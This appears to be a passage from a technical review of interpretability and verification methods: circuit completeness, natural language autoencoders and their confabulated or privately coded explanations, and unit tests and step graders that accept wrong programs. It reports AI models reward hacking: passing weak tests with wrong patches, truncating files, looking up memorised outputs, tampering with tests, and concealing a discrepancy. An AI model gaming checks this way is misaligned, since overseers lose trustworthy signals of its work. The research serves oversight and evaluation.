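Cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a swap can't improve a correct answer. Comparing losses input by input would expose the false hypothesis in both examples. Redwood chose to compare averages because some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and matching every output would mean explaining the noise too. By the time *Practical Pitfalls* appeared, its researchers had also begun to look at individual losses.

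A commenter on the post suggests treating causal scrubbing as a way to work out one prediction of a hypothesis, namely that the swaps won't affect the average output. Passing the test is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a false hypothesis can make a true prediction. Failing it is much stronger evidence against it, because a hypothesis that makes a false prediction is wrong in some way.

### How a circuit can omit a backup

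Researchers usually test a circuit by running the model on a normal input and replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted input, such as a similar text that calls for a different answer. Let G be the whole model, C the circuit, and D a measure of the difference between two outputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses three criteria. Faithfulness means that D(G, C) is small. Completeness means that D(C∖K, G∖K) is small for every set K of the circuit's parts, where ∖K means "with K disabled". Minimality means that every part makes a real difference when some such set K is disabled.

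A circuit with 20 parts has over a million possible sets K, so nobody tests them all. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) follow other recent work and instead remove the whole circuit from the model to check that performance collapses. They also measure the circuit's size as a share of the model instead of testing for minimality.

Chen and colleagues use logic gates to show what each test misses. Suppose a component B receives signals from two others, A1 and A2. In an AND gate, B works only if both inputs do. In an OR gate, either is enough. (They also define an ADDER gate, where each input contributes part of the effect.)

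| Inputs working | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | B works | B works |
| A1 only | B fails | B works |
| A2 only | B fails | B works |
| Neither | B fails | B fails |

If B is an OR gate, this case is like the earlier example of two identical circuits in parallel. A circuit that contains A1 but not A2 is faithful but omits the backup. It's also smaller than the circuit with both, so a researcher who values small circuits has a reason to leave out A2. But if someone disabled A1 to remove a dangerous behaviour, A2 would still produce it.

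The removal test catches this omission, because B still works after researchers remove A1 from the full model. However, the removal test misses omitted inputs to AND gates. Removing A1 is enough to make B fail, so a circuit that contains only A1 passes, although it could never produce the behaviour by itself. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest faithful circuit has every input to the AND gates but just one input to each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit has every input to the OR gates but just one to each AND gate. Both need all the inputs to ADDER gates.

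Redwood's robustness requirement would not necessarily reveal that an explanation omits one input to an OR gate. If the explanation contains A1, B already works without A2, so the predictions stay the same when an adversary adds A2 back. The requirement is better suited to finding parts that interfere with the circuit or add to its output than to finding a perfect backup.

### Which discovery methods find the backup

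Most methods for finding circuits use noising. They run the model on a normal input, replace activations with corrupted ones, and keep the connections whose replacement changes the output. Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but corrupting only one input to an OR gate changes nothing. Denoising starts from a corrupted input and restores normal activations. It finds both inputs to an OR gate, because restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but restoring only one input to an AND gate has no effect.

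Noising methods also differ in how much of an OR gate they find:

- Greedy search tests connections one after another and deletes those that make no difference. It deletes A1, because A2 keeps B working, and then has to keep A2. If it had tested A2 first, it would have kept A1.
- Linear estimation uses gradients to score every connection at once in the intact model, where neither A1 nor A2 matters on its own. It misses both, so the resulting circuit isn't even faithful.
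- Differentiable masks, which learn which connections to keep by optimising the circuit as a whole, find part of the gate.

Under denoising, the same three methods have the same problems with AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore propose running both procedures and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two procedures need equally strict thresholds, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified. In language models, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all needed.

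If a search keeps whichever backup it happens to test last, different runs should produce different circuits for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. The researchers used a greedy method to extract 75 circuits from five small language models for the task of copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were, and the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model had a separate mechanism for each.

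But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on equally common tokens gave different circuits. When Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, the same procedure told the rules apart, so the tests could detect real differences. They conclude that a single extracted circuit should not count as the unique mechanism, and suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs. That gives a more stable circuit, but if each run picks one of two equivalent backups at random, a majority vote could drop one or both.

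Makou and colleagues also found that many tests of faithfulness run a larger circuit than the one reported. A circuit is a list of specific connections, but these tests keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection on the list. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections.

### What a formal guarantee adds

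Researchers usually test a circuit on a limited sample of inputs, so it can match the model on all of them and still fail on a slightly different input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in a continuous region. A similar proof covers a whole range of replacement values for the parts outside the circuit. On the image models they tested, tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling.

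Proof can also make minimality precise. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and six components, whose output is the XOR of all six:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The symbol ⊕ means XOR. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, v₆ is always 0, and the network's output is just x₂. Four circuits that all compute x₂ meet increasingly strict standards:

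| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The second row shows why removing parts one at a time is not enough. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone from the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ makes the output wrong. But v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, so with both removed, v₁ still gives the right output. Stricter standards take more computation. For a network with n components, the simplest algorithms need on the order of log n faithfulness checks for quasi-minimality and n² for local minimality, and each check may itself require a computationally demanding proof.

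A proof over a region of inputs covers every input in that region, including those that sampling would miss, but it doesn't rule out omissions. In the toy network, the circuit v₁ and the circuit made up of v₂ and v₄ both compute the right output for every possible input, and neither has a surplus part. They get the answer in different ways, and a proof that one is faithful and minimal doesn't show that the other exists.

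### Explanations that rebuild an activation

A person still has to work out what a circuit's parts do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method that produces explanations in plain English. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.

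Let h be the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = mean of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when its text leads to a closer reconstruction. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The first autoencoders, for three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

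This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. The text affects the loss only through R(z), so two texts that lead to the same reconstruction get the same reward. A verbalizer can add a false sentence without losing reward if the reconstructor ignores it. It can even gain reward from a false sentence if the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence into a useful part of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the philosophical version of this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

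*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two ways such explanations can fail, using a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner on March 9, 2002. A verbalizer might write only that an award ceremony took place, omitting nearly everything specific, or it might name the wrong host or date. Reconstruction somewhat favours including more information, but only if it helps to rebuild the activation.

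In practice, false details are common. For a text about Korean historical records, the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder produced an explanation that named a Joseon dynasty chronicle the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details. As training went on, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

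### Changing one claim at a time

To find out how much the score depends on individual claims, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited a publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model picked out specific claims in the explanations and changed each to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text alone. Dingeto then ran the reconstructor on both versions and calculated

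Δ = score of the original text − score of the text with one claim changed

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers the score by more than a small threshold. The reconstruction depends on a grounded claim, but the claim can still be false.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, so for nearly all the claims a false alternative would have scored about as well. The grounded share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

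The editing had to be precise. When Dingeto tried another language model, it often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, and these extra changes made about seven times as many claims look grounded. In the final audit, 99.3% of edits changed only the intended claim.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the score is not very sensitive. In a separate control, a test based on reconstruction detected a topic only 28% of the time when Dingeto knew it was in the activation. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%. This estimate is rough because the control used a different procedure and looked for a topic rather than a detail. The other 98% of the claims weren't necessarily false, since a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction.

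Other tests suggest that the score comes mostly from the general meaning of the text. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the details may not have been in the activations. Simple classifiers that Dingeto trained to read information directly from the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist.

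A LessWrong post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, seems to report the opposite result. In its experiments, the reconstructor relied heavily on names and other specific details, even though 90% of them were false. For example, the explanation might mention "James" when the text was about "Mike". The two results may be compatible, because if the reconstructor uses a name only as evidence that the text is about a man, deleting the name would make the reconstruction worse, but replacing it with another man's name might not. The post is informal and weaker evidence than the audit.

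In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an autoencoder's reconstructor to test which of two whole explanations better matched an activation. The correct explanation matched better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original matched better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance.

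The reconstructor had two advantages over a human reader: it had trained with the verbalizer, and it could compare its reconstruction with the real activation. But Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, and they probably already contained some false claims.

### Private codes

In the released autoencoder, most specific claims had little effect on the score. In a synthetic setting, however, Dingeto found that the reconstruction depended heavily on false claims. Small networks read short stories built from a template, each with a character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the first three and before the last two, so it was clear what the activation could and could not contain.

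In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror, and would go on to paint and find a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing each detail had the following effect:

| Detail in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
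| shell | No | 0.00 |

The three details that mattered most were all false. "Paint" referred to something that had not yet happened in the story, so the activation couldn't have contained it. The verbalizer and reconstructor were trained together and apparently developed a private code, in which words like "market" and "paint" conveyed something other than their ordinary meaning.

Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto had a second, separately trained reconstructor read the same explanations. The false details in the code mostly stopped mattering, with the share that were grounded falling from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction.

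The larger autoencoders show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and reconstruction suffered only slightly. Denamganaï also found that rewording did little damage. The large autoencoders have some protection because they first learn to write ordinary summaries and are then penalised for drifting too far from that style. The penalty keeps the text readable but does not ensure that it is true.

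### Are the explanations still useful?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective does not require the explanations to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They treat the explanations as a source of hypotheses, reading them for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and checking important findings by other means.

This approach has produced discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, so researchers looked for a cause in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model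 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had computed the answer beforehand, and a separate method that traces the influence of features confirmed this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had autoencoder explanations but no access to the data that caused the misalignment. It succeeded less than 3% of the time when it had other interpretability tools but no autoencoder. The explanations helped, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

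Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check. The explanations suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested without mentioning it. This measured suspicion falls when researchers make a test look more realistic and rises when they make it look less realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only detects artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. The evidence shows that the explanations track something about the test, but not that Claude believes it is being tested.

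Explanations can also reveal information that a model has learned to withhold. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers were built for the original models and not adjusted for these versions, but they stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. This partly answers a common objection to such methods, that the verbalizer might just be reconstructing the nearby text. It can't have copied a word that the model never said, although it might have guessed the word from the hints.

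Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured usefulness more systematically. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations therefore revealed some information that the model had but could not readily report.

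Every measure of the explanations' usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information that an auditor would want in favour of information that does more to rebuild the activation. If so, the reconstruction score could rise while the explanations omit more of what an auditor would want.

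They also tried to reduce false claims directly. For the last 50 training steps, a language model checked the explanations against the source text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere, except that the explanations became less sensitive to concepts researchers had artificially added to the activations. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Vague explanations can avoid the penalty because they leave things out and so contain fewer claims that could be false.

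Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rewarding the F1 score for names and numbers, which falls if the explanation invents a name or leaves one out. They also reward preserving the gist and the details of the text. Their method recovered more of both than earlier verbalizers, and it invented patients' names far less often when given clinical summaries. But their reward, like Bazzani and Mossing's, compares the explanation with the source text, so neither can directly check a claim about what the model is planning or why it gave an answer.

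Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study with an extra objective that makes it keep chosen information in a form that a simple classifier can read from its activations. The classifier can then check the explanation without relying on the reconstructor. In a small language model trained to keep track of 64 common words, the classifier ranked true claims about those words above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. It still did so 95% of the time when an adversary chose false words to keep the reconstruction score high. The extra training gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

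## How often do unit tests accept wrong programs?

To turn a set of unit tests into a training reward, developers usually give a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For a program s and tests with inputs x₁ to xₙ and expected outputs y₁ to yₙ:

reward = 1 if s(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n, otherwise 0

Benchmarks often score a model's code by whether it passes unit tests. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks, one of which asks for the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) begins with a wrong answer that ChatGPT wrote for this task. The program finds the common elements and sorts them, but then converts the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Python usually arranges a few small whole numbers in a set by their remainders after division by 8, so 2,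 3 and 4 stay in order, and the program passes all of HumanEval's tests. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8, because 8 has a remainder of 0.

### Short programs

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find more such errors by generating extra tests. ChatGPT writes about 30 inputs for each task, and EvalPlus makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It then runs the model's program and a reference solution on each input and compares the outputs.

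Adding tests to HumanEval raised the average number per task from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its passing programs failed an extra test. The extra tests also reversed the ranking of ChatGPT and the open model Phind-CodeLlama. ChatGPT had scored higher, 73.2% to 71.3%, but now scored lower, 63.4% to 67.1%. Eighteen of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong. One was supposed to check dates but rejected every date on the 31st of a month because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

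The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues picked about 16 of the 764 tests per task, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them, close to its score on the full set.

A correct program can fail an extra test if the test is faulty or the task is ambiguous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on weak tests, examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed extra ones. As it applied more careful criteria, the share it counted as wrong fell from 69% to 48%.

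*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample, 2,000 programming contest problems from an existing dataset, and found that the dataset's tests accepted about 15% of wrong submissions. A language model then read individual programs, looked for weaknesses, such as a number that could grow too large for the computer to store, and wrote inputs to trigger them. An input counted only if it obeyed the problem's rules and a standard solution handled it correctly. Adding the valid inputs that made programs fail to the tests reduced the share of wrong submissions accepted to about 4% and barely changed the share of correct ones accepted.

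However, models' scores fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 points on a benchmark built from these attacks. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so there are few for weak tests to accept. If 80% of a model's programs are correct and the tests accept 15% of the wrong ones, its score is 83%, 3 points too high.

Shi and colleagues used the contest's official tests to decide which submissions were wrong, but official tests also accept some wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found 589 wrong submissions that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a contest site.

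Weak tests can also be concentrated in a minority of problems. In a sample of 257 training problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that the tests accepted 8.3% of wrong solutions on average, but the rate was above 5% for only 81 problems. Extra tests cut the average to 2.1%.

### Changes to existing software

In many newer benchmarks, a model must fix a bug in a real project. The best known, SWE-bench, uses bug reports from open-source Python projects and grades each patch (a set of code changes) with the developers' tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains that a reproduction test fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix, while regression tests check that other features still work. The reproduction test may cover only one example of the behavior requested in the bug report.

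SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that 93 annotators helped select. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), this screening measured only whether the tests reject valid patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked 49 of the tasks for the opposite error, tests that accept wrong patches. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and had it try to write patches that would pass without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the developers' fix on 6 to 12 inputs to compare their behavior.

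For 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% on average over three runs, or 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the developers' fix. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Rajan found that the tests for 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

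Without the comparison with the developers' fix, the first figure would have been 28.6%, because for three tasks the attacker's only passing patches were the correct fix. However, two valid fixes may differ on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. Counting only inputs that it does mention, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The sample is also narrow, since the 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

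These figures show how many tasks accept at least one wrong patch. This matters in training because a model may eventually find such a patch, but models trying to fix the bug may rarely submit one. Rajan therefore examined patches that other developers had used as training data because they passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the bug report. One model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. A second reviewer agreed on most of these and flagged others, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% in a newer set from NVIDIA.

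*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for recent models. In its audit, an AI agent listed the requirements in each task description, looked for any that a passing solution might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent confirmed that the description required the behaviour it checked. Of 4,487 passing solutions, 34.4% failed at least one of these tests.

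| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Violated a requirement | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |

The two highest rates are for benchmarks whose designers wrote new tests to avoid this problem, although the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

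Rajan's audit of DeepSWE found a very different rate, with only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) wrong. The two audits examined different patches, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement in the task description, which is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two model reviewers both marked 47 of these patches as wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of the 47, judged 20 harmless, and left 15 undecided.

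Yao and colleagues had a similar difficulty. When they ran tests written for one solution on other solutions to the same task, about half of the solutions that failed had passed their own audits. They attribute this mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. Since models made the judgements in both audits, the true rate for DeepSWE could lie anywhere between the two figures.

### Longer programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied how the problem changes with the size of a program. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as the specification required, and Zhao and colleagues calculated

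gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features that might interact, and one with 100 features has 4,950. If the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features, the tests cover a shrinking share of these pairs. In one database program, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping rows each worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

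Letting agents see tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, increased it by 25 points on a C compiler, and made little difference on several other tasks. Some of the gap, which Zhao and colleagues call "reward hacking", probably just reflects how hard it is to make the features work together.

### Why wrong programs pass

Many wrong programs pass unit tests because the tests omit the inputs on which they fail. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that should pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turns decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Yao and colleagues found a program that could replace part of a list with values from another list but failed when replacing a list with its own reverse, because it overwrote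 values it still needed.

A patch may also fix the example in the bug report but omit changes that the fix requires elsewhere. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that correctly changed how the web framework Django escapes special characters in text. The patch left out related changes to the code that processes web addresses, but the tests checked only the escaped text.

Other wrong programs pass because the tests don't check the property they violate. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the affected code from tests that run it without checking its deeper requirements. In one DeepSWE task, a program had to produce a smaller compressed file, and the tests compared only the file's length. One model cut the end off a valid file, which made it short enough but impossible to decompress. In two tasks from NVIDIA's training data, Rajan found that the tests checked only unrelated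 work the developers had submitted with the fix, so a patch that ignored the bug got full reward.

Tests can also miss side effects. Rajan describes a program that was supposed to encode a data structure so that it could be decoded later. The program kept some of the information in its own memory, so decoding worked only until the program closed. Tests that encode and decode in one run miss this error. Tests with small inputs may also miss slow programs. Stroebl and colleagues found a program that passed the original tests but timed out on larger inputs.

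Tests can also miss how a program gets its answer. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task to simulate fluid flow, which normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow step by step. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks by evaluating formulas for the exact solutions given in the task description.

Security is often the largest gap. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked and then attacked it. Six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but none passed both kinds of test on more than 25.1%. The tasks involve code in which developers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured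 difficult cases, so ordinary code is probably insecure less often.

Programs written by models can pass unit tests while missing stated requirements as well as unstated ones. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble fragments of network data. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments that none of the programs followed. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded.

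A test can miss a security flaw because it never tries a malicious input, or because it doesn't check for the harm that input causes. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a malicious archive write files outside its directory. A test that checks only the imported documents could miss this flaw even if it used a malicious archive.

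Some patches solve the problem but also make changes that nobody asked for. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measures these by removing parts of a patch and checking whether the task needs them. Ordinary tests give the same reward with or without the extra changes, unless those changes break something the tests check. But larger changes take longer to review and are more likely to contain defects. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) adds that patches can pass tests despite duplicated logic, needless complexity or higher resource use.

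Models sometimes tamper with tests or memorise the expected outputs, but Zhao and colleagues found that these deliberate exploits were rare compared with features that fail to work together.

### The limit to trying again

If running tests takes little compute, a developer can have a model write programs until one passes. Stroebl and colleagues showed that accepting wrong programs limits how well this can work. Suppose that tries at a task are independent, that each is correct with probability p and wrong but accepted with probability f, and that the tests accept every correct program. Each try then fails the tests with probability r = 1 − p − f.

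For the first accepted program to come on try k, the k − 1 tries before it must all fail. The probability that this happens and the program is right is r^(k−1) × p. The probability that it happens and the program is wrong is r^(k−1) × f. The first factor is the same in both, so it cancels out:

P(right, given accepted) = p / (p + f)

This doesn't depend on k, so allowing more tries can't improve it. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, an accepted program is right 80% of the time:

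| Tries allowed | No program accepted | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 6% | 75% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with EvalPlus's larger test sets. The accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts.

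The formula applies to one task at a time. Across tasks of mixed difficulty, accepted programs become less reliable as the number of tries grows. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.9 and f = 0, and half are hard, with p = 0.02 and f = 0.08. After one try, 92% of accepted programs are right, because nearly all of them solve easy tasks. With unlimited tries, every task gets an accepted program, but only 20% of those for hard tasks are right, so the overall figure falls to 60%.

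In this example, more tries still raise the share of tasks that get a correct program from 46% to 60%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if the tries were free.

Better tests raise the limit by reducing f. Another option is to compare the programs that pass instead of taking the first. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) generated up to 500 programs per task and used tests written by a language model to choose among them. Replacing the test writer with a model more than four times as large changed accuracy by only 0.5 points on one benchmark and 1.2 on another. The main problem appeared to be that the tests did not check behaviours that distinguish some wrong programs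 from right ones.

The formula assumes independent tries, so it doesn't strictly apply to agents that revise their work after each test, but choosing by test score can still select a worse program. In one SpecBench run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected a later program that looked up memorised outputs. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

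### Can formal specifications close the gap?

A proof covers every case, but a wrong program can still satisfy a weak specification, as the sorting program that returned an empty list did. A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output.

Some benchmarks therefore test whether models can write good specifications. *VERINA* (2025) compares the set of programs that satisfy the model's specification, φ̂, with the set that satisfy the correct one, φ:

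- The specification is sound if φ̂ ⊆ φ, meaning that it admits only correct programs.
- It is complete if φ ⊆ φ̂, meaning that it admits all correct programs.

By this definition, "the output is in order" is a complete specification of sorting, because every correct program satisfies it. It isn't sound, because a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. Other researchers use "complete" to mean that a specification leaves out no requirement.

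*CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter test, using 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. A model reads an English description, writes a specification in the proof language Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification, not just the model's own. A specification that omits a requirement fails at the first stage, because it cannot be proved equivalent to one that includes the requirement.

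This makes the result depend entirely on the reference, which people can also get wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, corrects errors in the benchmark. It also notes that most other benchmarks of this kind give the model a specification and test only the program or the proof. A high score on those doesn't show that the model would have included every requirement in a specification of its own.

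*VeriContest* (2026) checks specifications by turning their postconditions into programs and running them on wrong outputs, which a good postcondition should reject. Most of these outputs come from faulty versions of a correct program, and the rest from altering correct outputs directly. This can expose a missing requirement without a reference specification, but only if one of the wrong outputs violates that requirement and no other. If every wrong output for a sorting task is out of order, the postcondition "the output is in order" will reject them all but still accept the empty list.

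## Can a grader that checks each step notice a missing one?

Unit tests check only what a program returns. A grader of written mathematics can also read the working, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately. This is useful because a right answer can come from faulty working. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. But a PRM scores only the steps a solution contains, and a solution can also fail because it omits a necessary step.

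### Where step scores come from

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels and is still in common use. A step is "neutral" if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. It is "positive" if it also makes progress towards the solution, and "negative" otherwise. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict the labels.

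The difference between positive and neutral could help a PRM recognise padding. Early in the project, when labellers built solutions by choosing among alternative next steps, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. When scoring solutions, though, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive. This made little difference when they tested the PRM by having it pick a solution with the right final answer from 1,860 attempts (78.2% with neutral as positive, 77.4% with neutral as negative). None of the three labels marks a missing step.

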